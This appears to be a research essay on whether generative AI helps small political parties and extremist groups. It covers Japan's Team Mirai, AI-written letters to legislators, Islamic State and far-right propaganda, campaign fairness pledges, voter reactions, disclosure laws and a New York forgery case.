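In the lower house election of 8 February 2026, Team Mirai won 3.8 million proportional votes (6.7 per cent) and 11 of the 465 seats, more than the five it had aimed for. The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) puts the party's membership at only about 2,600.

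The chatbot can't have won many of these votes directly. It had answered nearly 39,000 questions by early March. Even if each question had come from a different person who voted for the party, those people would have supplied about 1 per cent of its votes. The AI tools may have mattered more as publicity and as proof that the candidates were competent, but nobody has measured that.

The party's position on tax is a stronger explanation. Almost every other party promised to cut the consumption tax on food. Chai and Crabtree (2026), in *The Untold Story of Japan's Election*, say that Team Mirai was the only party that clearly rejected a cut, so it was the obvious choice for voters worried about the national debt, while the other parties split the remaining voters. They also cite a survey in which 88 per cent of 50 economists doubted that abolishing the tax on food would help the economy.

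Anno's standing helped too. He was an engineer and a published novelist, and he had been in the news since his campaign for governor. Most of the party's candidates had technical or business careers and degrees from well-known universities. Such candidates probably appeal to people who distrust career politicians but don't want extremists. In an exit poll reported in Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026), 11.4 per cent of voters without a party allegiance chose Team Mirai, well above its overall share.

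The electoral system also allowed the party to win seats with a modest vote. It won all 11 through proportional representation and none of the 289 single-member constituencies, according to Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026). Anno has since opposed a plan by three larger parties to abolish 31 proportional seats, arguing in J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026) that it would make it harder for new parties to emerge.

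Team Mirai's votes were concentrated in Tokyo. Official results in 東京都選挙管理委員会's *衆議院（比例代表選出）議員選挙 届出政党等別得票率* (2026) show that the party won 13.1 per cent in Tokyo as a whole, 19.1 per cent in the central ward of Chuo and 6.6 per cent in the rural district of Nishitama. Tokyo cast about 12 per cent of Japan's proportional votes but 23 per cent of Team Mirai's. Outside Tokyo the party won just under 6 per cent.

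The final count of 11 seats also involved luck, both good and bad. The governing Liberal Democratic Party ran out of candidates on its lists and had to give up 14 seats, two of which went to Team Mirai, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties*. But Team Mirai lost two seats that its votes had earned in the Kinki region. Three days before the election, it had removed its leading candidate there after learning that he had worked for an AI company whose executives had been arrested for accounting fraud. The others on the regional list had done too badly in their constituencies to qualify. Experienced staff would normally check candidates' past employers, and the lack of a thorough check contributed to the loss of these seats.

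Team Mirai shows that a few unusually skilled people can now build and run software that would once have needed a large department. But most tiny parties don't have a leader who can write the code himself, although coding assistants keep making that skill less necessary.

Team Mirai is weak evidence about radical movements, because it is centrist and the other parties work with it. At its first convention, in July 2026, it confirmed that it would cooperate with government and opposition case by case, according to Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026). A neo-Nazi party that asked the public to edit its manifesto would probably attract mostly mockery. Even Team Mirai had trouble with its chatbot, which runs on Claude. Chai and Crabtree report that critics objected to the chatbot's dependence on a foreign company, and that its published code included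 a list of terms on which it would not give detailed answers.

Larger parties can copy the tools too. Team Mirai publishes the code for many of them. The Democratic Party for the People, which won 28 seats in the same election, has launched its own version of Team Mirai's app for volunteers, and Komeito adopted its fact-checking software.

### Asking people and getting them to act

The volunteer app, Action Board, gives people points for helping the party and ranks them. By late November 2025 more than 19,000 users, far more than the party had members, had recorded over 240,000 actions, about 13 each. The actions ranged from reposting a message to putting up posters and working at events, and Schneier and Sanders don't say how many were only clicks.

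Such an app addresses part of the free-rider problem by making it much easier for the organiser to ask members to take part and by giving them a small reward for doing so. But they still have to give the money, spend the evening or run the risk of marching with an extremist group.

Writing personal messages faster helps an organisation most when it has many people to contact. Suppose a message takes five minutes to write and 2 per cent of recipients come to a demonstration. A group with 300 contacts spends 25 hours writing to them all, and six people come. If AI cuts the time to 30 seconds a message, the group spends two and a half hours and still gets six. A party with 30,000 contacts would need 2,500 hours without AI, so it would probably never try. With AI it needs 250 hours, and 600 people come.

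A small group could get round this by using its members' contacts. Schneier on Security's *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (2025) imagines supporters telling their AI assistants to ask all their friends to donate or volunteer, in messages based on years of private correspondence. If forty members each had 200 contacts, the group could reach up to 8,000 people. However, members of a radical group may not want their friends to know they belong to it. Friends may also feel less obliged to answer if they realise software wrote the message, since a personal request is persuasive partly because somebody took the trouble to make it.

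Tufekci's account of fast-growing movements suggests that a group may also suffer later if AI takes over the shared chores that held it together. Team Mirai's app at least sends people out to put up posters and help at events, which is probably better for the party than giving them nothing to do.

### Protest movements

There is little evidence of protest movements using generative AI to organise. In the clearest case, opponents of a 2024 finance bill in Kenya built chatbots that explained the bill and gave information about government corruption, Schneier on Security reports. A movement without paid staff would have struggled to answer people's questions this way without chatbots. But the protests were large and had broad support, so they weren't a fringe cause, and nobody has shown that the chatbots increased turnout.

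There is even less evidence for 2025 and 2026. The best-known digital organising from those years took place in Nepal in September 2025, when young protesters used Discord, a chat platform, to debate and vote on who should lead an interim government. They needed a large group chat and a poll, neither of which requires generative AI. Protesters may well use chatbots to write slogans, translate instructions or look up their legal rights, but they have good reason not to say so where the police might see it. Researchers also find it much easier to collect posts than to see how a group plans a march.

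### When a letter costs nothing

Politicians pay attention to letters partly because writing one takes effort. A legislator who gets a hundred letters can infer that at least a hundred people cared enough to write. If software writes the letters, the legislator learns much less about how many people care.

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would notice the difference between letters written by people and by AI, as they describe in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023). They used human-written letters on six political issues to train GPT-3 to write hundreds more, some left-wing and some right-wing. They then sent about 35,000 emails, a random mixture of human and AI letters, to some 7,200 legislators and compared the reply rates. They found no detectable difference on three issues, and on the other three the AI letters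 got fewer replies, but only by about two percentage points.

So legislators did not discount AI letters much, probably because they couldn't recognise them and, in 2020, had no reason to look. A reply is also weak evidence of influence, because an office may answer politely and ignore the letter. The prediction is that legislators will discount letters once they know that any of them might come from a machine. Until then, a dishonest group of five can pass itself off as hundreds of worried constituents, but afterwards even an honest group will have trouble proving that it wrote its own letters.

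Small groups could lose influence even if nobody cheats. Suppose 200 people in a district passionately oppose a new road and 20,000 mildly support it. If a letter takes an hour to write, all 200 opponents write, but only 1 per cent of the supporters do, so the legislator receives 200 letters from each side. If a letter takes a minute, a fifth of the supporters write, and the legislator receives 4,000 letters for the road and still only 200 against it, although the opponents care as much as before.

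Letters were losing value before generative AI, because campaigns had long offered supporters form letters and online petitions. AI removes the remaining difference between a form letter and one a constituent wrote personally. It also helps people who write badly or in a second language to send a clear complaint. About ten million Americans have used the chatbot Resistbot to write to their representatives. Researchers estimated that people used AI to help write about a fifth of complaints to the US consumer finance regulator in 2024.

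Team Mirai has the same problem with the comments it receives. It bases questions in parliament on comments about bills from its site, and Anno told 조 (2026), in *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, that one person can currently submit many of them. The party plans to connect the site to My Number, Japan's national identity system, to stop people from submitting comments in bulk. Identity checks can show how many people commented, but not how much effort each person made. They may also deter members of radical groups, who have more reason than most people to avoid giving the authorities their names.

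Officials who stop trusting letters will presumably give more weight to things AI can't do for people, such as attending a meeting or donating. Small groups will then probably keep more influence over local councils, where it is unusual for forty people to attend a meeting, than over national legislators.

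## How extremist groups have used generative AI

Violent extremist groups have unusually strong reasons to want free media tools. They depend on publicity, but they have little money, platforms delete their accounts, and television stations won't sell them airtime. If cheap production and translation were enough to strengthen a radical movement, these groups should have benefited early and visibly.

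Not all extremist groups are small. Islamic State once governed large parts of Iraq and Syria, and it is now a loose alliance of armed groups with online supporters in many countries. But all are radical, and the law and other political groups exclude them almost completely. Most of the evidence on their use of generative AI comes from analysts who watch their chat rooms and channels, so it covers what supporters post but little of what members do in private.

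### The first experiments

The earliest test came from outside the movements. *AI Extremism* (Baele and Brace, 2024) describes how the engineer and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model in 2022 on posts from /pol/, a racist forum on the anonymous message board 4chan, then let a bot post its output there. Real users couldn't work out why their forum had suddenly become so busy. Baele and Brace call this "platform boosting", which means making a forum look more popular than it is so that real people join. Kilcher's experiment suggests that fake participants can go unnoticed, but /pol/ already had a large audience, and nobody knows whether bots would bring people to an empty forum.

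Extremists quickly took an interest in generative AI. Six days after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a user of an Islamic State chat server called it "smarter than most activists", according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms find terrorist content, gathered early examples of extremists using generative AI, including deepfakes from Hamas's armed wing and AI-made posters in channels that support al-Qaeda. The organisation later archived more than 20,000 pieces of AI-made extremist content, and it believes far more circulates on messaging apps.

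That total is only about what two or three major German parties posted in the last four weeks of the 2025 campaign. An archive only ever grows, so a rising total doesn't show that groups are using AI at a rising rate. To show that, someone would have to count the groups' other material too.

One of the biggest early campaigns promoted Muhammad Qasim, an Islamist preacher. It used AI to make well-known Muslim scholars, and even Barack Obama, appear to endorse him as the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect. According to Baele and Brace, the campaign's three most common hashtags had more than 540 million views on TikTok. These totals can include posts by critics and unrelated users, and many fake accounts were promoting the videos. Still, the case shows how cheaply made fakes can help an obscure figure in particular, by letting his promoters use other people's fame. Imran Khan's party,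 by contrast, cloned a voice that millions already wanted to hear.

### Islamic State's newsreaders

In the best-known case, a supporter of Islamic State posted a news bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader on the group's chat server. The bulletin covered the March 2024 attack that killed more than 130 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue in Moscow. Broekaert and Clarke report in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the bulletin started an argument among supporters about whether they could use tools that companies had trained on unbelievers' data. Later videos blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on imitating living beings.

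Two more bulletins followed in May 2024, claiming an attack in the Afghan province of Bamiyan and a bombing in the city of Kandahar. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) attributes the bulletins to Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Broekaert and Clarke attribute them to an ISKP supporter, which would mean that the most famous example of a terrorist organisation using AI was a supporter's work.

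Television-style bulletins had not become routine when Wells (2025) reviewed the public evidence more than a year later in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, and the groups still made most of their propaganda with ordinary audio, video and image tools. Such bulletins once needed a presenter, a camera and something like a studio, so they should have become common once they were much cheaper to make.

ISKP kept encouraging its supporters to learn about AI. In June 2025 its English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, called AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim. The publisher soon withdrew that description as a mistake. Other jihadist groups had reportedly ridiculed it, according to Harmouch's *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* (2026). The practical advice stayed in print, but Broekaert and Clarke found it shallow. One article suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas,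 such as a modest fashion label. A detection tool judged that a passage urging readers to adopt AI was entirely AI-written. In February 2026 Politico reported on the magazine's advice to use chatbots "responsibly" for research and propaganda, according to Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026).

### Supporters as translators

Translation has spread further than the newsreaders, probably because it solves a more common problem. Islamic State publishes its most important texts in Arabic, which many potential recruits can't read. Bolpagni describes one example. The Al-Battar Foundation, an unofficial media outlet, records Arabic readings of editorials from Islamic State's weekly newspaper, *al-Naba*. In May 2025 a supporter ran one of these recordings through Whisper, a free OpenAI model that transcribes speech and can translate it into English, and used the result as subtitles. The supporter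 posted the video in a chat room with more than 10,800 users, and another user praised the translation the same day.

The example shows that translation now takes little effort. One volunteer could have subtitled all of the more than seventy such recordings Al-Battar had made, but Bolpagni describes a single video. Its first viewers already supported the group. To win new supporters, someone had to post it on larger platforms. Bolpagni observed that these remove English propaganda more readily than Arabic, so a translation reaches more people but stays up for less time.

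Official organisations also use AI translation. Broekaert and Clarke think that Islamic State's central media offices have probably used it, and Harmouch cites a July 2025 United Nations report that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, translates its messages with AI. A strict religious movement can accept translation more easily than an artificial newsreader, because the words still come from its own leaders.

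### Far-right images

The far right has used AI images more widely than jihadists have. Wells lists Italy, Germany, France and Ireland as countries where AI images and videos supported anti-immigration campaigns, and legal parties such as the AfD have done the same. Baele and Brace describe how far-right accounts shared obviously artificial pictures of muscular men in Irish green, including one of the fighter Conor McGregor, during and after the Dublin riots of November 2023. The pictures glorified the rioters and gave supporters something striking to share, and were not meant to pass as photographs.

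AI images circulated after a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024. Within three hours, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI image of knife-wielding men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, next to a crying child. The post drew about 900,000 views, according to CREST. A TikTok account with no earlier posts got 57,000 views for its AI-made protest posters, though Tech Against Terrorism linked their spread to networks of bots. An anti-immigration Facebook group used an AI image of a crowd to invite people to a rally in Middlesbrough, and others used a music generator to make xenophobic songs.

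Buarque (2025), in *The Weaponisation of AI*, argues that artificial intelligence played a key role in the riots that followed. Much of that argument concerns recommendation systems, which spread false and racist stories regardless of who made them. Image generators mainly saved time, letting an account illustrate a rumour while people were still searching for news. A crude photomontage might have spread just as well, and we can't tell from view counts how many viewers joined a riot.

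Users of /pol/, the forum that Kilcher had tested, also made AI images. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, collected 900 images linked to the forum between April and July 2024 and identified 66 distinct AI-generated ones. Of these, 19 were racist, 19 were antisemitic and six used Nazi imagery, with some overlap. Nearly 70 per cent showed recognisable people or characters.

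The study is useful evidence of what /pol/ users made with AI, but not of how often they made it. Its figure of 7 per cent is not the share of all images on /pol/ that were AI-made, because more than 800 of the 900 images came from a Twitter account that reposted material from the forum, and the rest came from threads about "memetic warfare", where users discussed image generators. The classifier also counted only images it scored above 0.85 as AI-made, so it probably missed many.

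### How much of the propaganda is AI-made

The best figures on how often extremist groups use generative AI come from Britain. In *Exploiting the Algorithm*, Sibley and Bowes counted AI-generated posts by seven far-right groups and activists on X, mostly from January to 9 May 2025. The table orders the seven by number of followers.

| Account | Followers | AI posts | All posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
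| Tommy Robinson | 1.2 million | 16 | 818 | 2.0% |
| Active Patriot | 180,000 | 7 | 775 | 0.9% |
| Britain First | 136,000 | 27 | 1,192 | 2.3% |
| Steve Laws | 100,000 | 4 | 934 | 0.4% |
| Homeland Party | 43,000 | 4 | 551 | 0.7% |
| Truth Hurts | 32,000 | 0 | 182 | 0% |
| Patriotic Alternative | 2,000 | 4 | 212 | 1.9% |

Wells cites this study for a figure of around 2 per cent, which fits the three accounts that used AI most heavily. Across all seven accounts, 62 of 4,664 posts used AI, or 1.3 per cent. That is almost the same as the 1.4 per cent that Kruschinski and Votta found for German parties of all kinds in early 2025, and well below the AfD's 7 per cent. The smallest account used AI about as often as the largest.

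Both studies probably missed some AI images, and the British one covers only seven accounts. The low share is still surprising, because in December 2024 X had made Grok, its chatbot and image generator, free to British users in the app where these accounts were already posting.

A share this small limits how much AI could have helped. In Germany, AI posts drew 34 per cent more engagement than other posts. If the same was true for the seven accounts and their AI posts replaced other posts, AI raised their total engagement by 0.013 × 0.34, or less than half a per cent. If they would otherwise have posted nothing, the gain was still under 2 per cent. The calculation doesn't rule out an occasional hit like the Southport image, which can matter more than hundreds of ordinary posts.

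### Why organised criminals moved faster

Wells concludes that terrorists and violent extremists had been slow to adopt generative AI and that their use of it was ad hoc and experimental. He compares them with organised criminals, who also work in secret, are pursued by the police and have access to the same software. But the criminals had already made AI part of their ordinary business. They used cloned voices and faces for fraud, generated sexual images of real people, and ran a market in language models built for crime.

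The comparison helps to rule out some explanations. A lack of skills or money is an unlikely explanation, because many AI tools are free and easy to use. Wells finds it unlikely that platforms were removing extremists' AI material while failing to stop their other material. It also seems unlikely that old, hierarchical leaderships were too slow to see the possibilities, since some criminal organisations with the same traits adapted.

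Extremist recruiters also need people to stay committed for months or years, whereas a fraudster needs to deceive a victim for perhaps an hour. The fraudster knows immediately from the payment whether the method worked, but a recruiter may never learn which video persuaded someone. A recruit who later discovers that a preacher's voice was fake may leave the movement, while a fraudster has already gone by the time a victim discovers that the voice on the phone was fake.

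### Legitimacy, secrecy and habit

Baele and Brace had anticipated this problem. They use "legitimacy hazard" for the risk that an ideologue or cleric loses authority when followers find out that software produced his work. "Authenticity depletion" is a more gradual process in which a group that relies heavily on synthetic material begins to seem less authentic than its rivals, even without a scandal. Telling followers about the AI would reduce the first risk but not the second.

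They predicted that groups would use AI least where authority matters most. Islamic State, for example, would leave it to unofficial supporters and to lesser products such as magazines, and keep it away from religious rulings and poetry. The evidence mostly fits. Wells found that most AI material came from Islamic State's supporters rather than official accounts, and the AI-written passage that Broekaert and Clarke identified was in a magazine. But age could also explain this pattern. Many of the supporters are young and used to making memes, and *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes younger jihadist supporters embracing mass-produced AI content. These supporters don't seem to worry much about authenticity.

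Al-Qaeda has been more cautious than Islamic State. Its supporters have circulated AI images and a guide to chatbots, but Harmouch found posts in its channels arguing that relying on AI for religious research showed ignorance. Harmouch links the difference to strategy, because al-Qaeda expects a war lasting generations and vets its messages carefully, while Islamic State has always wanted immediate, visible effects.

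Some far-right groups distrust AI companies. In May 2025 Paul Golding, the leader of Britain First, complained that Grok was left-leaning. Other users called it "woke", and some said they had stopped using it.

Groups that fear infiltration may also decide that slightly better posters aren't worth the risk of using a commercial chatbot. Every request leaves a record on the company's computers, which could alert the police or give them evidence. Pro-Islamic State media were already publishing advice on using ChatGPT safely in August 2023.

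The simplest explanation is that existing tools work well enough. Wells suggests that extremists may be content with their present methods. The terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer argues in an unpublished 2026 paper that jihadists have had no operational need for generative AI. GNET's *Create, Share, and Support* (September 2026) described Islamic State supporters making unbranded propaganda with CapCut, a widely used video editor.

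Baele and Brace take the opposite view. They cite research that found a shortage of skilled media workers to be one of the main bottlenecks in terrorist propaganda, and they expect AI to remove it. The quality of AI-written text is unlikely to be the obstacle. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele et al. (2024) confused leading experts with AI-written text that imitated Islamic State magazines and forums for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of relationships. The experts found the texts highly credible. If extremist groups had mainly lacked good writing, their supporters could have produced it with AI by 2024.

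### Has AI won them recruits?

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin made the fullest sceptical case in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point. They assess a technology by what it can do, how easily a group can get it, and what it achieves. Generative AI does well on the first two, because it makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce and almost anyone with an internet connection can use it. But many people in the places where terrorism is worst have no connection. In Chad, for example, only 13 per cent of people were online in 2025.

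Glazzard and colleagues found little evidence that generative AI has brought extremist groups more recruits. Their explanation resembles Simon and Altay's argument about elections, that people ignore most of what they see, judge the rest by what they already believe, and listen to people they know. They add that becoming a terrorist is a slow, social process that nobody has shown how to automate. Everyone else, including governments that campaign against extremism, can also publish more, so attention becomes scarcer for all of them. Baele (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that the technology strengthens both extremists and strong states.

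The argument is weaker for small changes than for large ones. Extremist groups don't publish membership figures, and recruits rarely name the post that convinced them. Glazzard and colleagues themselves note that researchers struggle to agree on when radicalisation begins and ends. Somebody would probably have noticed if AI had doubled the number of recruits across Europe, but probably not if it had helped a group of forty find five more members, even though that would be a great success for the group.

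Chatbots are the most likely way for AI to replace some of a recruiter's work, given how much conversations moved opinion in the persuasion experiments. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, has run a chatbot that produced Holocaust denial, according to CREST. Nobody seems to have measured whether the chatbot changed its users' views. Gab's users are probably already sympathetic to the far right, so the chatbot might keep supporters more easily than it finds new ones.

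Security officials have been more alarmed. *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025), an Associated Press report, quotes a post on a pro-Islamic State website urging supporters to use AI because intelligence agencies feared it would help recruitment. American lawmakers heard that Islamic State and al-Qaeda had held workshops on AI. John Laliberte, a former National Security Agency researcher who now runs a security company, said that AI lets even a small group without much money "make an impact".

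Most of this evidence shows what the groups intended or what the software could do. The strongest claim about results is Klepper's report that violent groups in the Middle East and antisemitic groups elsewhere used fake pictures of injured babies from the war in Gaza to recruit members. Klepper doesn't say how many people joined because of the pictures, and real photographs of that war were just as shocking. Marcus Fowler, a former CIA officer who works for a security company, told Klepper that the more advanced uses were still "aspirational". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda and recruitment but not to transform terrorism overnight.

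Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, has better evidence of change. Neves, who monitors extremists for the company Moonshot, argues that they are moving from scattered experiments with AI to organised use. Jihadist channels on Telegram now teach followers about AI in a series of lessons. "Sovereign citizens", who believe that ordinary laws don't bind them, share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. They also promote Freemanbot, a chatbot that gives legal advice based on their beliefs.

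Freemanbot may matter more than another poster would because it helps members directly. A person fighting a parking fine or a tax demand can get help at any hour without a volunteer. In Olson's terms, this is a separate personal incentive to take part. The advice is likely to fail in court, but Neves points out that losing can deepen the user's sense of grievance. His examples show that extremists are becoming more organised, but he gives no figures for how many people use the bot or attend the lessons, so it is unclear how common this is. He also finds that extremists remain well behind cybercriminals.

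Extremist groups' private use of AI may be more advanced than their public propaganda suggests. According to ADF Magazine, Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State's West African branch. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that in July 2026 she said these groups had adopted AI "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", with dedicated units and training. The interviewees had last been involved in 2024, so the groups were already using AI this way when analysts of public propaganda saw only scattered experiments.

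Juelich's findings seriously challenge Hegghammer's claim that jihadists had no need for AI, and they are a reason to distrust estimates based only on what groups post. But the interviewees included commanders and technical specialists, who were more likely than ordinary members to encounter AI tools, and their accounts mostly concern fighting rather than recruitment. Both organisations are also armed groups with territory, money and foreign trainers, and a cell of forty people with none of these would find it much harder to set up a dedicated unit.

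## Norms, laws and access rules that bind some groups more than others

A neo-Nazi party and a Christian democratic one pay about the same to make an AI image, but the Christian democrats can risk much more by publishing it. They could face hostile headlines, a quarrel with coalition partners or a complaint to the election authorities. A party that journalists already condemn and nobody will work with has less to lose. Outsiders could therefore gain more from AI than established parties, even if the software helped everyone equally.

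In symbols, a dubious AI post is worth publishing when

g > q × (R + L)

where g is what the group gains from the post, q is the chance that anyone traces the post to the group, R is the damage to its reputation and L is the legal penalty. For a post on a party's official account, q is 1. For an anonymous page, like the one that two far-right Dutch members of parliament ran in 2025, it is much lower until somebody investigates.

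### Germany's fairness agreement

On 22 December 2024, two months before Germany's federal election, the SPD, CDU, CSU, Greens, FDP and Left signed an agreement on fair campaigning. The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024) reports that the AfD was not involved and that the BSW refused to sign.

The SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024) commits the signatory parties to clearly label any AI-generated image, video or sound recording. They also promised not to use deepfakes to attribute false statements to rivals, set up fake accounts, or target voters by religion or sexual identity. The agreement has no penalties, and the parties' head offices were to resolve any alleged breach between them. The labelling rule doesn't cover text, so a signatory could publish a leaflet written by ChatGPT without disclosing it.

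The AfD could hardly have signed, because the preamble rules out any cooperation with it. Political exclusion can free a party from norms in this way. Coalition partners can threaten to leave a party that cheats, but the AfD had no coalition partners.

The agreement probably explains less of the AfD's lead in AI images than its timing suggests. It allows AI images as long as parties label them, so it doesn't directly explain why the established parties used so few. The BSW, like the AfD, hadn't signed it, yet researchers found almost no AI images in the BSW's posts. The agreement also didn't bind the small parties outside the Bundestag, and most of them posted no AI visuals that anyone detected. It may have led the signatories to label more of their AI content, but the two studies of the campaign differ on how often they did.

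Stephanie Geise makes a broader claim about attitudes, that far-right parties have fewer qualms about using AI. ZeMKI adds that the AfD exploited AI as quickly as it had exploited TikTok, and that other parties benefit less partly because they keep to ethical principles. The AfD's benefit was probably modest. Even if AI caused all the extra engagement that AI posts drew in the 2025 campaign, it raised the party's total engagement by only a little over 2 per cent.

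Swiss parties went further in an earlier pledge. According to Swissinfo, the signatories agreed to declare any use of AI in their campaigns and not to use it to attack opponents. The Radical-Liberals didn't sign, but promised to ban abusive uses such as deepfakes. A similar ban on AI attacks would have restricted the AfD much more than its rivals, who used AI for attacks far less often in 2025.

### Do voters punish parties for using AI?

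If voters turn against parties that use AI dishonestly, a party with many moderate voters has a strong reason to avoid such uses. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested whether voters react this way in three studies with more than 7,600 Americans.

In the first study, 1,199 people each judged some of 15 ways a campaign might use AI. The table gives the percentage who said a use worried them and the percentage who thought it broke campaign norms.

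| Use of AI | Worried | Breaks norms |
|---|---|---|
| Fake supporters on social media | 76 | 70 |
| Deepfakes attacking a rival | 72 | 68 |
| Making advertisements more effective | 64 | 58 |
| Writing campaign texts | 63 | 55 |
| Transcription | 54 | 53 |
| Deciding where to spend money and time | 50 | 48 |

People disliked deceptive uses of AI most, but about half objected even to using it for transcription. If people found out, a small group that drafts its leaflets with a chatbot would face much of the same disapproval as a campaign that fakes a rival's voice.

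The second study randomly assigned 1,985 people to read about deceptive uses of AI, read about more ordinary uses, or read nothing. Reading about deceptive uses made people more worried, but it didn't significantly change how much they liked the parties or how fair they thought elections were.

The third study tested for a penalty directly. Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents and told some of them that candidates of one party had used AI to deceive voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that their own party had broken the rules, but they liked it no less than before. Opponents and independents didn't lower their ratings significantly either. Further statistical tests ruled out any substantial change.

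On this evidence, R is close to zero for both large and small parties as far as voters are concerned. Supporters of a radical party might mind AI deception less than other people do, but no experiment seems to have tested this. They could hardly be much more forgiving than the Democrats and Republicans in this study, who didn't punish their own party at all. If established parties hold back more than radical ones, the cause is more likely to be journalists, coalition partners, their own members or a mistaken fear of voters.

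The result may not hold everywhere. Participants read short descriptions and did not see a video or a week of hostile news coverage. American voters also have only one other major party to turn to, and many detest it, whereas a disappointed Green voter in Germany can switch to the SPD or the Left. Jungherr and colleagues warn that voters in multi-party countries may react differently.

Small parties may also face a risk that this design couldn't detect. Americans formed their opinions of the Democrats and Republicans over many years, so one more accusation changes little. If the first thing people hear about a new party is that it faked an endorsement, they have nothing else to judge it by. An AI scandal could hurt an unknown moderate party more than a well-known one. An extremist group probably loses little if its supporters expect the press to attack it, unless its authority depends on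 its words being genuine, as that of jihadist preachers does.

Large American parties can also protect their reputations by leaving risky advertising to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. Political consultants told the Washington Post in September 2026 that they expected campaigns to leave more of their AI advertising to these groups (quoted at length in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters*, 2026). Katie Harbath, a consultant and former Meta executive, told the newspaper that campaigns already give such groups their riskier and more negative material. A rich party can thus lower q and still have the attack made. A small party has no super PAC, though its members can open anonymous accounts.

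### Disclosure laws

More than 30 American states have laws that limit deepfakes in campaigns, according to the Post. Many of these laws require a disclosure, some add criminal penalties and some exempt clear satire. The Post found that states often lack the resources to enforce them, and that opponents have challenged some as unconstitutional. Overall, the laws made no detectable difference to how much AI content candidates used.

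Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers all member states, requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the material is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For obvious satire and fiction, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. As adopted in 2024, the Act set this duty to start on 2 August 2026, so it did not bind anyone in Germany's 2025 campaign. In December 2025 the Bundestag (2025) published a report on deepfakes that still identified gaps in the law.

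Article 50 of the EU AI Act has two limits that matter for radical groups. The Act doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a supporter who posts a fake from a private account may be exempt. Its definition of a deepfake may also exclude some of the images that worried people most in 2025, such as realistic pictures of menacing crowds that never existed. These pictures don't clearly resemble any existing person or event, so regulators or courts will have to decide whether they count.

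Adding a label is free, but finding out which rules apply can be expensive. Suppose a legal check costs $500 per video. In the earlier cost model, a group that reaches 20,000 people with a $100 AI video pays 2.5 cents per view, and a party that reaches 5 million pays 2.0 cents. The legal check raises the group's cost to 5 cents per view and barely changes the party's. Legal advice is a fixed cost, as production used to be, so it could cancel much of the advantage that AI gives a small group.

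But this applies only to groups that pay for the check. A group that ignores the law saves the $500 and pays nothing until someone enforces it, and even then a fine does little to deter an association with no assets. Disclosure laws are therefore likely to cost small, law-abiding parties more, relative to their size, than large parties or groups that ignore the law.

Labels may also deter honest campaigns from using AI. The Post reports that people are less likely to trust messages they know AI wrote, although one experiment described earlier found that a label didn't make the messages less persuasive. Campaigns seem to expect disclosure to hurt them. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told the newspaper that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'"

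### The arrest of Jonathan Rinaldi

The clearest case of legal action against a small campaign involves laws unrelated to AI. Jonathan Rinaldi ran as a Republican for a New York City Council seat in Queens in 2025. AInauten's *Can AI equalize political campaign ads* reports that he posted AI-generated graphics in the style of CNN, including one post that falsely claimed the Democratic incumbent, Lynn Schulman, had dropped out. Schulman won by a landslide.

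On 24 June 2026, more than seven months after the election, the authorities arrested Rinaldi for third-degree forgery and possession of forged instruments (ABC News, *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts*, 2026). Prosecutors say one post used the real logo of the Queens Jewish Alliance to claim its endorsement, and another invented a *New York Post* story about a Democratic councillor endorsing Rinaldi, with a doctored photograph of the two shaking hands. Rinaldi would neither confirm nor deny making the posts, and calls the case an attack on free speech. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

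When the head of the Queens Jewish Alliance complained, Rinaldi allegedly gave an outsider's justification, replying that fighting the establishment required "every available tool". But the tools brought no visible benefit. A fake endorsement might persuade some voters for a few days, but the supposed endorser has good reason to deny it, and a denial from a respected local organisation probably reaches the same voters.

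AI made the alleged forgeries quicker to produce, but it may also have made them easier to prosecute. The complaint quotes instructions that Rinaldi allegedly typed into an image generator, including one to "face swap the man on the left". Cutting and pasting the same picture by hand would have left no such record of intent.

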